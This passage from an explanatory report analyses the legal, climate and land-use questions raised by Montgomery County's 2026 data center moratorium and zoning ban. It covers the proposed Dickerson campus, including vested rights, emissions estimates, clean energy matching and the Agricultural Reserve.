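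The 2024 approval may also have a time limit. Montgomery County has generally given the holder of a conditional use two years to get a building permit or start the use, with extensions available. Two years after Byrne's decision was November 20, 2026. If that limit applies and Terra did not get an extension, the approval may have expired.

### Does Maryland law protect the project?

A landowner with a vested right can finish a building and use it even if a later zoning change prohibits it. In some states the right vests as soon as the developer files a complete application, but in Maryland it vests much later.

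Maryland's highest court described the test in a 1969 case from Prince George's County, *Richmond Corp. v. Board of County Commissioners*. The owner must get the permit the ordinance requires and then begin using it on the land, so that the neighborhood can see what the land is for. Buying land and paying for plans and engineering is not enough.

In *Prince George's County v. Sunrise Development* (1993), the court said the second requirement is met only if a reasonable member of the public who inspected the site would recognize the work as the start of a building that the old zoning allowed. The developer lost even though it had done a small amount of foundation work.

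Atmosphere does not meet this test. It has no building permit and has not started construction. Terra removed coal and contaminated soil, but that cleanup would have suited almost any industrial use, so it did not show the neighborhood that a data center was coming. Even an early start by Atmosphere might not have helped, because the schedule in its petition begins with sediment controls, demolition, clearing and grading before any work on retaining walls and buildings.

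Atmosphere could argue that the 2024 conditional use is itself the required permit, but it would still have to show visible construction. The argument would also protect only the approved plan for seven data centers, not the five different ones Atmosphere wants to build.

Having an application under review does not protect the project either. In *Layton v. Howard County Board of Appeals* (2007), a dispute over an animal sanctuary's special exception, the court held that a change in zoning law generally applies to cases still in progress. The ban therefore applies to the pending amendment unless the council provided otherwise.

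Zoning estoppel, a fairness argument, might suit Atmosphere better. It would stop a county from enforcing a new rule against an owner who had spent heavily, in good faith, because of something the county did. Maryland courts have discussed it but been reluctant to apply it.

Some facts would help Atmosphere. The county approved data centers on the site in 2024, its permitting department agreed with the legal reading behind that approval, and the company then paid for engineering, noise and traffic studies. But Byrne had refused to grant a general approval and warned that a changed plan would need a new decision. Atmosphere also filed its petition to the hearing examiner in late May 2026, after two councilmembers had introduced moratorium bills. It would struggle to argue that it expected the rules to stay the same, at least for money it spent after January.

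### Does a transition clause exempt Dickerson?

When a council changes a zoning rule, it can include a transition clause that lets projects already under review continue under the old rule, even if the courts would not require it.

In their April draft, Balcombe and colleagues proposed the opposite, applying the new standards to every data center without a building permit, including Dickerson.

The council may have dropped the April clause when it replaced the siting standards containing it with the ban. Either way, the ban probably covers the Dickerson project. If the council kept the clause, the project is covered because it has no building permit. If the council dropped it without a replacement, the ordinary Maryland rule applies, and the project is covered because it has no vested right. Only a clause protecting projects with a conditional use would change the result, and accounts of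 the July vote do not mention one.

The moratorium does not seem to exempt Dickerson, regardless of what Glass's original bill provided. It covers projects without a building permit, and Barnes reported in September that the Dickerson proposal was on hold.

### What happened to Atmosphere's appeal?

Atmosphere's only reported legal challenge is an appeal against the executive order, not the council's measures. Elrich confirmed the appeal on July 16. The Banner reported that Atmosphere filed it with the county's Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings, where the hearing examiner works. Nature Forward describes it as a court case, but The Banner's account is more specific.

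The company argued that Elrich had overstepped his authority. It also argued, in a passage Nature Forward quotes, that the county "impermissibly [changed] its mind on the interpretation of Cable Communications Systems."

The first argument is reasonable. An executive can give orders to his departments, but suspending a whole class of permits comes close to changing the law, which is the council's job. Elrich had said in February that he could not impose a moratorium alone.

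The county could reply that the order made little difference. If the permitting director, Sabbakhan, was right that the zoning ordinance did not allow data centers anywhere in the county, his department had to refuse the permits even without the order. So the dispute over Elrich's power depends partly on the dispute over the ordinance.

On that second dispute, Atmosphere has some support from a newsletter the council president wrote on July 9, almost four weeks after Sabbakhan's letter. In it, the president wrote that data centers "are allowed in every zone in the County." Mo-Co Alliance quoted the line to correct it, but for Atmosphere it is evidence that the older reading was still widely accepted. It does not show that the older reading was right, though, and an agency can usually correct a mistaken reading of the law.

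The county might also have argued that Sabbakhan's letter was only guidance, so there was nothing to appeal. In *Chiusano v. Two Farms*, a Maryland appeals court considered a similar letter from Baltimore County's planning director. Judge Tang held that opponents could not appeal it to the county's Board of Appeals because it was not a final action. The comparison is imperfect because the Baltimore County director had no authority to make the decision in his letter, while Montgomery's ordinance lets the permitting department decide how to classify an unlisted use.

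No outlet appears to have reported a ruling on Atmosphere's appeal. The council's moratorium has since replaced the order, so a ruling may no longer have any practical effect. Even a win would not restart the Dickerson project, because the zoning ban now defines large data centers as a separate use and prohibits them, regardless of what "cable communications system" meant before.

### Can Atmosphere challenge the council's measures?

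"They can't appeal it," Fani-González told The Banner after the vote on the moratorium. "It's done."

She was right in a narrow sense, because an administrative appeal challenges a decision by an official or department, and the moratorium is a law passed by the council. The Banner noted that the moratorium may be harder to challenge than Elrich's order because it went through public hearings and the full legislative process.

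But a developer can still sue, asking a Maryland circuit court to declare one of the measures invalid or to rule that it does not apply to the developer's project. It could also wait for the county to refuse its application and raise the same arguments on appeal. Atmosphere might try at least three arguments.

**The council did not follow the right procedure.** This argument is stronger against the zoning ban than against the moratorium. The February 24 hearing was about the original siting rules, and the council adopted the ban 13 days after the sponsors announced the change. If the council did not hold another hearing, Atmosphere could argue that the public never had a proper chance to comment on what passed. Courts usually let lawmakers amend a measure after a hearing, but this amendment reversed the measure's purpose. Even if Atmosphere won, the council might only have to hold a hearing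 and vote again.

**Terra could argue that the measures took property without compensation.** The U.S. Constitution requires a government to pay when a regulation is so restrictive that it amounts to taking someone's land. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Montgomery's moratorium is much shorter and leaves Terra free to pursue other industrial uses, including the battery project that Byrne approved. The zoning ban is more vulnerable to this claim because it has no end date, and the claim would become stronger if the council went several years without writing permanent rules.

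But waiting is also risky. A zoning change in Harford County, Maryland, blocked a company's planned rubble landfill, and a jury later awarded the company about $45 million. In 2020, Maryland's highest court ruled that the company had filed its claim too late, and the company received none of the money.

The argument that the project has a vested right to continue would be difficult to win, for the reasons above.

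Court rulings on data center moratoriums depend heavily on local law. In 2026, a North Carolina state judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's one-year moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The developer had proposed a 750 MW project for cryptocurrency mining and spent $11 million on the plan.

Atmosphere may well have spent a large amount too, but the case is a poor guide to Maryland. A North Carolina statute limits moratoriums and can protect developers who have spent substantial sums in good faith after an earlier approval. Maryland's courts look for a permit and visible construction instead.

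In the other ruling, a federal court largely dismissed the developer DC BLOX's suit over Nashville's moratorium on data center permits, Akers reported in October in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Federal judges generally leave zoning to local governments unless a rule has no rational purpose, and Montgomery's council could easily point to water, noise and electricity costs. If Atmosphere does sue, a state court is probably the better place for its arguments about procedure and vested rights.

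### The November hearing

The county scheduled a public hearing on Atmosphere's amendment for November 12 and 13, 2026, according to Nature Forward. No outlet appears to have reported whether the hearing took place or what resulted.

The project may be delayed. The application had to pass other reviews first. County agencies were due to discuss it on June 2, and the Planning Board was expected to hold its own hearing in late July or early August, according to Action Network. The council adopted the ban around the same time.

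Even if the hearing went ahead, the examiner could not approve a use that the zoning ordinance prohibits. She could take evidence and postpone a decision, put the case on hold until the council writes new rules, or dismiss or deny the petition. Atmosphere could also withdraw it.

A postponement would suit Atmosphere best. It would keep the case open and preserve the work already done, although the company would probably have to revise its plans to meet whatever standards the council adopts. Atmosphere could appeal a denial, but its legal case would be weak.

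### Governor Moore's order

A state task force would also review Dickerson under Governor Wes Moore's September 2026 order, because the campus would far exceed the order's 25 MW threshold.

The task force will compare each project with five state priorities and give it one of three ratings: "aligned", "conditionally aligned" or "not aligned". Barnes reports that the priorities include making data centers pay their own way, sharing the economic benefits with Marylanders and giving communities a voice.

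A good rating from the task force could influence the council, but it would not let Atmosphere build. County leaders told Barnes that the state's framework would inform their decisions but not replace them. If the task force rated Dickerson "aligned", Atmosphere could answer the complaint that nobody independent had examined the project. A "conditionally aligned" rating might be more useful to the county, which could adopt the state's conditions as its own.

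The ratings' effect will depend on how strictly the task force applies them. "Pay their own way" could mean paying for a substation, which Atmosphere has already promised to do. It could also mean covering the increase in capacity prices that a new campus causes for other customers, which would be much harder to calculate and collect. Environmental groups called the order too vague and asked lawmakers for a statewide pause instead. Steven Findlay of the Sugarloaf Citizens Association read the order twice and found it hard to understand.

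### Who has to act before early 2028?

People who did not write the July measures will make most of the decisions. County voters elected an executive and a council in November 2026. Jawando, who had originally wanted a two-year pause, was the Democratic nominee for executive in a heavily Democratic county. At least three of the council's 11 seats were due to get new members, because he, Glass and Friedson had run for executive instead of reelection.

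| Who | What they have to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| State researchers | Finish the study of how data centers affect Maryland | Due in September 2026, reportedly delayed until December |
| The new county executive | Keep or reverse the permitting department's June reading; sign or veto any change to the moratorium | From December 2026 |
| The state legislature | Decide whether to pass a statewide pause or new rules | The 2027 session, January to April |
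| Office of Legislative Oversight | Complete the report on data centers that the council requested | No reported date |
| Planning Board | Review the permanent zoning measure and prepare its climate assessment | Before the council votes |
| The new council | Decide where large data centers may go, if anywhere, and under what standards | No deadline, but the moratorium ends in early 2028 |

The state study is behind schedule. The General Assembly cleared the legislation for it in December 2025 with bipartisan support, according to WTOP's *From power plants to data center campus* (2025). Mo-Co Alliance reported in July that the study would probably finish in December rather than September. Legislators would still have it before their 2027 session, but a longer delay would leave them and the council much less time to use it.

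Before the sponsors changed course in July, councilmembers told the alliance that they wanted to vote on siting rules by October 31, 2026. They now have until the moratorium expires in early 2028.

For Atmosphere, the timing of the permanent rules matters more than the end of the moratorium. If the council adopted rules in October 2027 and a revised application took almost 11 months, as the first one did, the hearing examiner would not decide until about September 2028. Atmosphere would then still need site plans and building permits. If the council adopted rules in early 2027, Atmosphere could finish most of its reviews during the moratorium and apply for building permits as soon as it ended.

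Atmosphere has not publicly given up on the project. On the day of Elrich's order, McBride called Dickerson "Montgomery County's most appropriate location for a data center campus," and before the council's final vote he said the company remained committed to working with the county. It is harder to judge whether Atmosphere can afford to wait, because it has not named a tenant or completed the purchase of the land.

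## How do the measures fit the county's climate goals?

Keeping the Dickerson campus out would avoid adding roughly a tenth to the emissions Montgomery County reports. Total emissions might fall by much less, or not at all, because a developer could build the same campus in another county on the same electric grid. The strongest climate argument is therefore for requiring large data centers to run on clean energy, which is what local climate groups mostly asked for.

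### The targets and the county's progress

In December 2017 the council declared a climate emergency and set targets of cutting greenhouse gas emissions 80 percent by 2027 and 100 percent by 2035. Both use 2005 as the baseline, according to a workgroup report reproduced by the Montgomery County Planning Department (2020). The county now describes the 2035 target as net zero, which allows some emissions if trees or other means remove the same amount from the air.

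Montgomery County's greenhouse gas emissions fell 32 percent between 2005 and 2023 while its population grew 16 percent, according to The MoCo Show's *Montgomery County Greenhouse Gas Emissions Drop 32% Since 2005 Despite Population Growth*. The emissions figure comes from the county's latest inventory, compiled by the Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments, a regional planning body.

Most of that drop came before 2021. Emissions in 2020 were already down 30 percent, or 32 percent after counting the carbon that trees absorb, according to The MoCo Show. The county gained two percentage points over the next three years or made no progress, depending on whether the 2023 figure also counts trees. The comparison is a little unfair to the county because the pandemic kept many people from driving in 2020.

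News coverage of the latest inventory gives no total in tons, but earlier figures allow an estimate. The county cut emissions by 3.97 million metric tons between 2005 and 2020, according to Montgomery Community Media's *County’s Greenhouse Gas Emissions Decreased 30 Percent Over 15-Year Period*. If that was a 30 percent cut, the county emitted about 13.2 million tons in 2005, and a 32 percent cut from that level leaves about 9 million in 2023. MoCo360 (2023) gives similar rounded totals, 13 million tons for 2005 and 9 million for 2020.

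The 2027 target allows about 2.6 million tons. To meet it, the county would have to cut emissions by more than 6 million tons in four years, after cutting about 4.2 million in the previous 18 years. It will almost certainly miss the target with or without data centers, and the Dickerson campus could hardly have opened by then. Climate Coalition Montgomery County (2026), an alliance of local groups, told the council in February that the county was "clearly not on track".

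The 2035 target matters more for Dickerson, because the campus could be running by then. If the campus emitted a million tons a year, that would be a modest part of the county's current total but more than a third of the 2.6 million tons the county hoped to reach in 2027. The July measures only prevent new emissions of this kind and don't reduce the 9 million tons the county already produces.

### How does the inventory count electricity?

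The Council of Governments follows a U.S. and an international standard for community emissions inventories. Under these standards, a county counts the emissions from the electricity its homes and businesses use, even if the power station is somewhere else. The usual method is to multiply the electricity used by the average emissions of the regional grid. In 2020, energy use in homes and businesses made up 49 percent of the county's emissions and transportation 40 percent, according to Montgomery County's *Climate Action Progress*.

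Under this method, closing the Dickerson coal station improved the county's inventory only slightly. The station sent its power to the regional grid, and the county counted just the part of the grid's emissions that matched local electricity use, so the closure helped by lowering the grid's average emissions. A data center on the same land would burn fuel only in its backup generators, but the county would have to count emissions from all the grid power the data center used.

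When a Montgomery County resident uses a website or an AI model that runs across the river in Ashburn, the emissions from the electricity count toward Loudoun County's total. Montgomery's inventory does not include them because it leaves out supply chains and personal consumption.

A cleaner grid was one of the main reasons for the county's progress up to 2020, and according to MoCo360, officials and activists said the county could not take all the credit. The grid could also undo some of that progress. If data centers in Virginia keep coal and gas stations running longer, the grid's average emissions rise, and so do the emissions the county records for electricity its residents already use.

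### The Planning Board's climate assessment

The council had a formal climate review of data centers, but it covered the January version of ZTA 26-01, which allowed them in industrial zones. That review, the Montgomery County Planning Board's February 2026 *Climate Assessment for ZTA 26-01*, used two checklists of 19 activities each. It rated the likely effect on each activity but did not estimate emissions in tons.

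| Rating | Emissions and carbon storage | Resilience to climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 6 | 3 |
| Indeterminate | 10 | 8 |
| No impact | 3 | 8 |

The board gave a negative rating where research links an effect to data centers in general, and an "indeterminate" rating where the effect depends on the site or design. For example, the measure required planted buffers, which might add trees, but construction might also clear existing ones. Without knowing the site, the board could not tell which effect would be larger.

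That is reasonable for a zoning rule covering many properties, but the board could have been more specific about Dickerson. Atmosphere had already filed its application there, and in 2024 the board had approved a forest plan for the property that stated how many acres to clear and how many to protect.

Its most serious finding on emissions was that electricity use could have a "major negative" effect. Data centers run continuously and use more power than other commercial or industrial buildings, and the January measure did not require any of that power to be renewable. Emissions rise as long as fossil fuel stations supply part of the extra demand.

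The board gave electricity efficiency the same rating, again because data centers use a lot of power. This rating adds little information, since a building can use power efficiently and still need a lot of it.

The assessment also doesn't isolate the difference the January measure would have made. Its negative ratings describe the effects of data centers, but developers could already apply to build them in almost any zone because the county was treating them as cable communications systems. The measure would have limited them to industrial land. The board said it expected few new data centers because few sites would qualify. Still, a single campus the size of Dickerson would have a large effect on the inventory.

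The board recommended that the council consider three kinds of standards:

- **Energy.** The county would have to find that a data center would not impair county and state climate goals. Developers would offset the electricity they use with on-site renewable power, storage or purchases that lead to new renewable capacity.
- **Heat.** Developers would use measures such as cool roofs, light-colored pavement and shade trees.
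- **Water.** The council would limit the use of drinking water for cooling and reduce harm to water quality and supply.

The energy recommendation includes a benchmark called Carbon Usage Effectiveness. This is the carbon dioxide from all the energy a data center uses, divided by the energy that reaches its computers. If the grid emits 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour and the site needs 1.2 kilowatt-hours for every one its computers use, the ratio is 0.42. Cleaner power and more efficient cooling lower the ratio, but it does not limit total emissions, so a 300 MW campus can have the same score as a 3 MW server building.

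In their April draft, the sponsors adopted part of the water recommendation by banning the use of drinking water for cooling. In July they replaced the siting rules with a ban on data centers in every zone. Fani-González and colleagues did not mention a new climate assessment in their memo announcing the change, and the board does not appear to have published one before the council voted 13 days later.

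A review of the ban would also have depended on whether the ordinance already allowed data centers. If it still allowed them as cable systems, the ban prevents a major increase in the county's emissions. If no zone allowed them, as Sabbakhan said in June, the ban mainly makes the existing prohibition harder to reverse.

The Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight, the council's research office, conducts separate climate reviews of bills. In *Bill 4-26* (2026), its review of Glass's task force proposal, the office concluded that it could not predict the effect of a study before knowing the findings. It does not appear to have published a review of Expedited Bill 19-26, which became the moratorium.

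### Would the campus emit a million tons a year?

The best-known estimate of the campus's emissions comes from the Chesapeake Climate Action Network (CCAN), a regional advocacy group. Its director, Mike Tidwell, said the campus would cause 1 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, as much as 200,000 cars, and raise the county's emissions by 12.5 percent. In February, Siglin (2026), a volunteer for the group's political arm, told the council that the estimate assumed 300 MW of grid power at a typical level of use.

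A campus that drew 300 MW all year (8,760 hours) would use 2.63 million megawatt-hours (MWh). It would cause a million tons if each MWh produced about 0.38 tons.

This is close to the average for PJM's grid. Gas supplies a little over two-fifths of PJM's electricity and coal about 15 percent, and most of the rest comes from nuclear plants. Gas plants emit roughly 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh and coal plants roughly 1 ton, so the grid average is about 0.33 tons per MWh.

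Tidwell's figure fits even better if he meant American short tons of 2,000 pounds, which would make his rate about 0.35 metric tons. His comparison with cars also suggests short tons, because it works out to 5 tons per car, and the federal figure for a typical car is 4.6 metric tons, or about 5.1 short tons.

The county total is less certain. Tidwell's percentage implies 8 million tons. For 2020, Siglin used 8.6 million, while the inventory figures imply about 9.3 million. The lower totals may subtract the carbon that trees absorb. Adding a million tons to the 2023 total of about 9 million is an 11 percent increase.

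The table below repeats the calculation for the larger capacity of 360 MW that Nature Forward reports, and for a campus that uses 70 percent of its capacity on average. All percentages assume a county total of 9 million tons.

| Capacity and average use | Electricity per year | At 0.38 tons per MWh | At 0.33 tons per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW, 100% | 2.63 million MWh | 1.00 million tons (11%) | 0.87 million tons (10%) |
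| 360 MW, 100% | 3.15 million MWh | 1.20 million tons (13%) | 1.04 million tons (12%) |
| 300 MW, 70% | 1.84 million MWh | 0.70 million tons (8%) | 0.61 million tons (7%) |
| 360 MW, 70% | 2.21 million MWh | 0.84 million tons (9%) | 0.73 million tons (8%) |

The 70 percent rows are more realistic because operators keep spare capacity and computers rarely all run at full power at once. Those rows suggest emissions of 600,000 to 850,000 tons a year. The inventory total might be somewhat lower if the Council of Governments uses a federal average for the eastern part of the grid, which is cleaner than PJM as a whole.

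A higher number is also defensible. Nuclear plants and wind farms already run whenever they can, so when a new customer connects, gas and coal stations usually supply the extra power. If the campus ran at 70 percent of 300 MW, a million tons would mean 0.54 tons per MWh, which is plausible for a mixture of those stations. This "marginal" rate is better for estimating what the campus would add to the atmosphere, though the average rate better predicts what the county would record.

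Tidwell's estimate is therefore roughly right. His 12.5 percent figure is probably too high for the county's inventory, but a single data center would still be a very large addition.

By the same arithmetic, a 24 MW data center, which the 25 MW threshold leaves out, would cause 70,000 to 80,000 tons of emissions a year at full power, a little under 1 percent of the county's total. Several of them could together cause a substantial share of the emissions Dickerson would have produced.

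### Would the emissions just move elsewhere?

PJM's grid covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. If Atmosphere's future tenant rented space in Loudoun County, Virginia, instead, mostly the same power stations would supply it. The emissions would be recorded in Virginia rather than Montgomery County, but they would not be lower.

The demand could move elsewhere, even within Maryland. Nature Forward's *Quantum Frederick, Frederick County, MD* describes a data center park in the next county where Aligned Data Centers is building a 260 MW campus and Amazon Web Services plans a 300 MW one. Frederick's pause may slow newer proposals, but Aligned had two buildings under construction by October 2025.

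The effect on total emissions depends on how much of the refused capacity developers build elsewhere. Suppose the Dickerson campus would have caused a million tons of emissions a year, and developers replace 80 percent of it on the same grid. Montgomery's inventory would be a million tons lower than with the campus, but total emissions would be only 200,000 tons lower. The 80 percent is invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the real figure for this project. Total emissions could rise if the replacement burned gas in its own turbines and emitted more per MWh than the grid average.

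A data center blocked at Dickerson would probably not be fully replaced elsewhere, because good sites are scarce. Dickerson already has high-voltage lines and pipes to the river, and a developer may wait years for the same amount of power at another site. Losing Dickerson could therefore delay the computers or lead a company to build fewer of them. But a delay helps the climate only if the grid is cleaner when the replacement opens or if the data center never makes up the lost operating time.

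Another reply is that the pauses work better together. A developer turned away from Dickerson would find moratoriums in several other Maryland counties. Azhar (2026), in *Maryland Under Pressure as Local Moratoriums Supercharge Opposition to Data Centers*, reported that environmental groups wanted the state to slow the industry's growth and adopt a statewide policy. A statewide policy would stop developers from moving between Maryland counties, but it would not keep them out of Virginia, where the industry is much larger.

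Supporters can also point out that every county could make the same excuse. If each one approved a campus because its neighbor would otherwise take it, local climate targets would not restrain data centers at all. This is a fair criticism of using displacement to justify approving any project. It also supports common rules across the region, since one county acting alone would still have little effect on the total.

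The most persuasive reply is that the county can require a cleaner project as a condition of approval. Tidwell said his group was not opposed to data centers, and asked where anyone could build a green one if not in Montgomery County. If the council allowed the campus only with new clean power, the developer would have to add generation that it might not have paid for in another county. A permanent ban would give up that opportunity. The climate case for the July measures is stronger if the council uses the pause to write an energy standard than if the ban continues.

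### What clean energy conditions did people propose?

County Executive Marc Elrich's draft recommendations from early 2026 contain the most detailed list of measures. They predate the pause he ordered and would have let data centers proceed under conditions. Developers would have had to install as much solar power as possible on roofs, parking lots and open ground, and report regularly on energy efficiency and emissions.

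On-site solar would barely affect Dickerson's emissions. Even if panels covered all 110 acres, they would produce perhaps 20 to 30 MW in strong sun and about 5 MW on average over the year. The average is under 2 percent of 300 MW, and the buildings would take up much of the land. Almost all the clean power would have to come from off site.

Another of Elrich's conditions, labeled "Bring Your Own Generation" in the draft, deals with this by requiring data centers to supply 80 to 100 percent of their annual electricity from on-site generation or dedicated sources elsewhere. It would probably do more than any other condition on the list to keep a campus from increasing demand on existing power stations.

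Dedicated power can still come from gas. The draft asks developers to "maximize" clean energy but doesn't require all the dedicated supply to be clean. Its firm minimum is 10 percent more clean energy than Maryland requires of electricity suppliers. That requirement is due to reach 50 percent in 2030, so the minimum would then be 55 or 60 percent, depending on whether the extra 10 percent is relative or means percentage points. A developer could supply the rest from a new gas plant, in which case the campus would still cause substantial emissions.

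Elrich also proposed long-duration batteries so that a data center would not need diesel during short power failures. The batteries would help neighbors more than the climate. Generators supplying 300 MW for 50 hours a year would emit about 11,000 tons of carbon dioxide, roughly 1 percent of the emissions Tidwell expects from the grid power. The climate benefit would be larger if the operator also charged the batteries when clean power was plentiful and used them when it was scarce.

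Others wanted a stricter rule on the main power supply. Siglin asked the council to require data centers above a minimum size to use all or mostly clean energy, and Climate Coalition Montgomery County wanted data centers to bring their own renewable power. Jawando called for 100 percent clean energy, without offsets or credits, and said the county should not allow a project if the grid could not handle it.

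In April, the zoning measure's sponsors proposed that data centers "purchase and produce" 100 percent clean energy, according to MoCo Monitor's *Council Proposes Stricter Data Center Rules Under ZTA 26-01* (2026), although their published draft contains no such requirement. Councilmember Laurie-Anne Sayles was more cautious, telling the AFRO newspaper's Megan Sayles that she had not yet seen a U.S. data center run entirely on renewable energy and first wanted to know what Maryland's grid could support.

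Even a strict clean energy condition might not reduce the emissions in the county's inventory. If the Council of Governments applies the grid's average emissions rate to all electricity, a campus that buys solar power from another county would count about the same as one that buys ordinary grid power. The county would need to report such contracts separately to show their effect. Otherwise, a ban would look much better in the inventory than a clean energy rule, even if the rule reduced total emissions more.

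### Annual and hourly matching

A promise of 100 percent clean energy can mean either annual or hourly matching. Under annual matching, a company buys as much clean electricity over the year as its data center uses. Under hourly matching, clean power has to cover the data center's demand in each hour.

A hypothetical campus that draws 300 MW around the clock uses 7,200 MWh a day. If it contracts with solar farms that produce a steady 900 MW for eight hours on a typical day, they also generate 7,200 MWh, so the campus is 100 percent clean when measured by daily totals.

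During the eight sunny hours, however, the campus uses only 2,400 MWh of the solar power, and the other 4,800 MWh goes to other customers. In the remaining 16 hours, the campus takes 4,800 MWh from the grid, much of it from gas and coal. Measured hour by hour, only a third of the campus's electricity is clean.

Annual matching still has some value because the extra solar power lets other stations burn less fuel during the day. The benefit depends on which stations those are. As more solar farms are built, the midday power they replace becomes cleaner, while the campus still needs power at night. EPRI, a research organization for the electricity industry, distinguishes buying 100 percent renewable energy from consuming it, and says that using such purchases to lower reported emissions is controversial.

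Hourly matching is harder and usually more expensive. A developer would need a mix of sources, such as solar, wind and nuclear power, and a lot of storage. In the example, batteries would have to store 4,800 MWh during the day for use at night, before allowing for losses or cloudy weather.

Whether the clean power is new also matters. If Atmosphere bought credits from a wind farm that was already running, the farm would produce the same electricity as before and the campus would still add demand. The Planning Board's recommendation avoids this problem by asking for purchases that create new renewable capacity. Elrich's draft counts "annual electricity demand", so it would allow annual matching. To limit nighttime emissions, the council would have to write an hourly standard, or at least raise the required hourly share over time.

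### What has Atmosphere promised?

Atmosphere has not committed to running the campus on 100 percent clean energy from the day it opens. It promotes sustainability plans that might later include small nuclear reactors, the Southern Maryland Chronicle reported in March. But its representatives said in county meetings that they would rely on PJM's grid, with diesel generators for backup.

Small reactors could in principle supply clean power day and night, which would make hourly matching much easier. But only a handful operate worldwide, and the possible reactor has no specified date. It would not reduce the emissions of a campus that opens on grid power until it was running.

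Wallace and Cirner made no offer on clean energy when they listed the project's advantages for the council. Atmosphere later promised that the data center's user would pay for all its electricity, but the promise did not cover where the power would come from.

A firm commitment to clean energy is harder to get without a tenant. A large technology company might bring its own clean energy contracts, while a developer renting to many smaller customers might leave the choice of energy to each of them. The council could instead attach the energy requirement to the conditional use, so that it would bind whoever ran the campus.

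## How do the measures fit the county's land-use goals?

The July measures save little or no farmland at Dickerson, because Atmosphere would put its buildings on land the county already zones for heavy industry. They protect more farmland elsewhere, where the old cable classification let a developer apply to build a data center in a field. They also overturned the sponsors' January approach, under which Dickerson would have been one of the few places in the county where a large data center could go.

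### The 1980 plan and its tools

In 1956 Maryland became the first state to tax farmland at a lower rate, hoping to make farmers less likely to sell to developers. But farmland kept disappearing, and scattered suburbs were expensive to supply with roads and sewers, according to a passage from the 1980 plan quoted on Montgomery Planning's web page about it, *Agricultural and Rural Open Space*.

The county adopted that plan, the Preservation of Agriculture and Rural Open Space Functional Master Plan, to protect enough farmland in one place for farming to survive as a business. The plan identified an Agricultural Reserve of 110,000 acres, about a third of the county, and another 26,000 acres of rural open space, according to Montgomery Planning's *Master Plan Review* (2014).

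The main tool was a new zone, which the county renamed the Agricultural Reserve (AR) zone in 2014. It cut the number of houses an owner could build from one per five acres to one per 25. In return, owners received one development right per five acres, which they could sell to builders elsewhere.

The owner of a 100-acre farm, for example, could build four houses instead of 20 but had 20 development rights. She could sell 16 of them to a builder, who could use them to add homes in an area planners had chosen for growth, and still build her four houses. The Maryland-National Capital Park and Planning Commission's *Gaithersburg Vicinity Master Plan* (1985) designated some of these receiving areas. The 1980 plan also called for a county development rights fund, a zone in which owners could group houses on part of their land, and full participation in the state's farmland preservation program.

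Most of these tools limit houses. A data center needs no development rights, so the main barrier to building one on a farm is the zoning ordinance's table of uses. That barrier was weak until mid-2026, because the cable classification made data centers a conditional use in the AR zone. A developer would still have had to show that the project substantially conformed to the 1980 plan, which would have been difficult on working farmland.

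The zoning ban closed that route to large data centers. Whether smaller ones can use it depends on whether the permitting department keeps its June interpretation of the ordinance.

### The power station in the plan

The coal station had been running for about 20 years when the county adopted the plan. Planners labeled the land the "PEPCO site", after the local electric utility. They recommended no rezoning and did not consider what might replace the station, according to Montgomery Planning's 2024 staff report on Terra's application.

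Little land in this part of the county is zoned for heavy industry. The 2014 review lists 321 acres of heavy industrial land, or 0.42 percent of the 76,500 acres in its zoning table, while 93 percent is in the AR zone. Terra's 239 industrial acres probably make up about three-quarters of the 321.

Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner argues that its project fits the plan because the buildings would stay on the industrial land. An opponent could answer that the 1980 planners were accepting an existing power station and had no reason to approve of any industry that followed it.

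Atmosphere has the better argument before a hearing examiner, who has to compare the project with the plan's recommendations. A data center would not contradict any of the plan's recommendations for this site. The opponent's argument is more useful before the council, which can adopt a new plan.

### Thrive Montgomery 2050

The county council adopted its general plan, Thrive Montgomery 2050, in October 2022 to replace one from 1964. The plan says most growth should go into existing centers and along major transportation corridors, where people can live near transit, shops and jobs. The Agricultural Reserve should remain mainly for farming, open space and environmental protection. Economic competitiveness is another main goal. The plan leaves the zoning of particular industrial sites to more detailed plans and the zoning map.

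A large data center is hard to place under this plan because it takes a lot of land and employs few people. Building one beside a transit station would waste a site that could hold homes and offices. Clements (2026), writing for Greater Greater Washington, a group that promotes better land use and transportation, told the council that using such land for data centers would be irresponsible when buildable land was so scarce. He supported limiting them to industrial zones.

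That policy protects the transit corridors, but it leaves few places for a large campus, and one of the biggest is inside the Agricultural Reserve.

### Would the campus harm the Reserve?

The Dickerson campus would cover about 110 acres, or 0.1 percent of the Agricultural Reserve's original area. In 2024 the planning staff noted that Terra proposed no development on AR-zoned land or on the two best classes of farm soil. Reusing a former coal site is also easier to defend than clearing a new site.

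The promised forest protection is worth somewhat less than its size suggests. Of the roughly 398 acres that the 2024 forest plan would put under easement, 343 are on agricultural land. Terra planned no buildings there, and the zone would allow at most about 17 houses on Terra's 440 agricultural acres. The other 55 acres are on industrial land, where an owner has more reason to clear trees.

An easement would still last longer than zoning, which a later council could change. But Terra can wait to record it until just before demolition, clearing or construction begins. If no project goes ahead, the forest may never get that protection.

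The objection to the campus is mostly that buildings running day and night would bring industrial activity back to a site that has been quiet since the station closed. Montgomery Agricultural Producers (2026), a farmers' group, asked the council to protect the Reserve from "future commercial encroachment" and said rising energy costs were already straining farms. The group still supported the January zoning measure, which would have left Dickerson eligible.

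A second campus would need land outside Atmosphere's site, where Terra has only about 129 industrial acres, some of them forested or prone to flooding. To build beyond those acres, a developer would need the council to rezone farmland or allow data centers in the AR zone. The first campus could make such a request more likely, because the new switchyard and fiber network would make nearby land more attractive, but the council could refuse.

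The county has less control over electrical equipment such as Atmosphere's switchyard, which the AR zone permits by right. If the campus grew or others were built, new lines and substations could spread onto farmland without a zoning vote. The council could address this in the permanent rules by requiring developers to show all the electrical equipment their projects would need, including any outside the industrial zone.

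### How much industrial land does the county have?

Montgomery Planning reported in February 2026 that the county has 3,211 acres of industrial land, about 1 percent of its area. Dickerson and a stone quarry at Travilah account for 613 of those acres, or 19 percent. Much of the rest is in old business parks and along roads. The Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight lists clusters in Clarksburg, Germantown, Montgomery Village, Derwood, North Bethesda, Lyttonsville and Bethesda.

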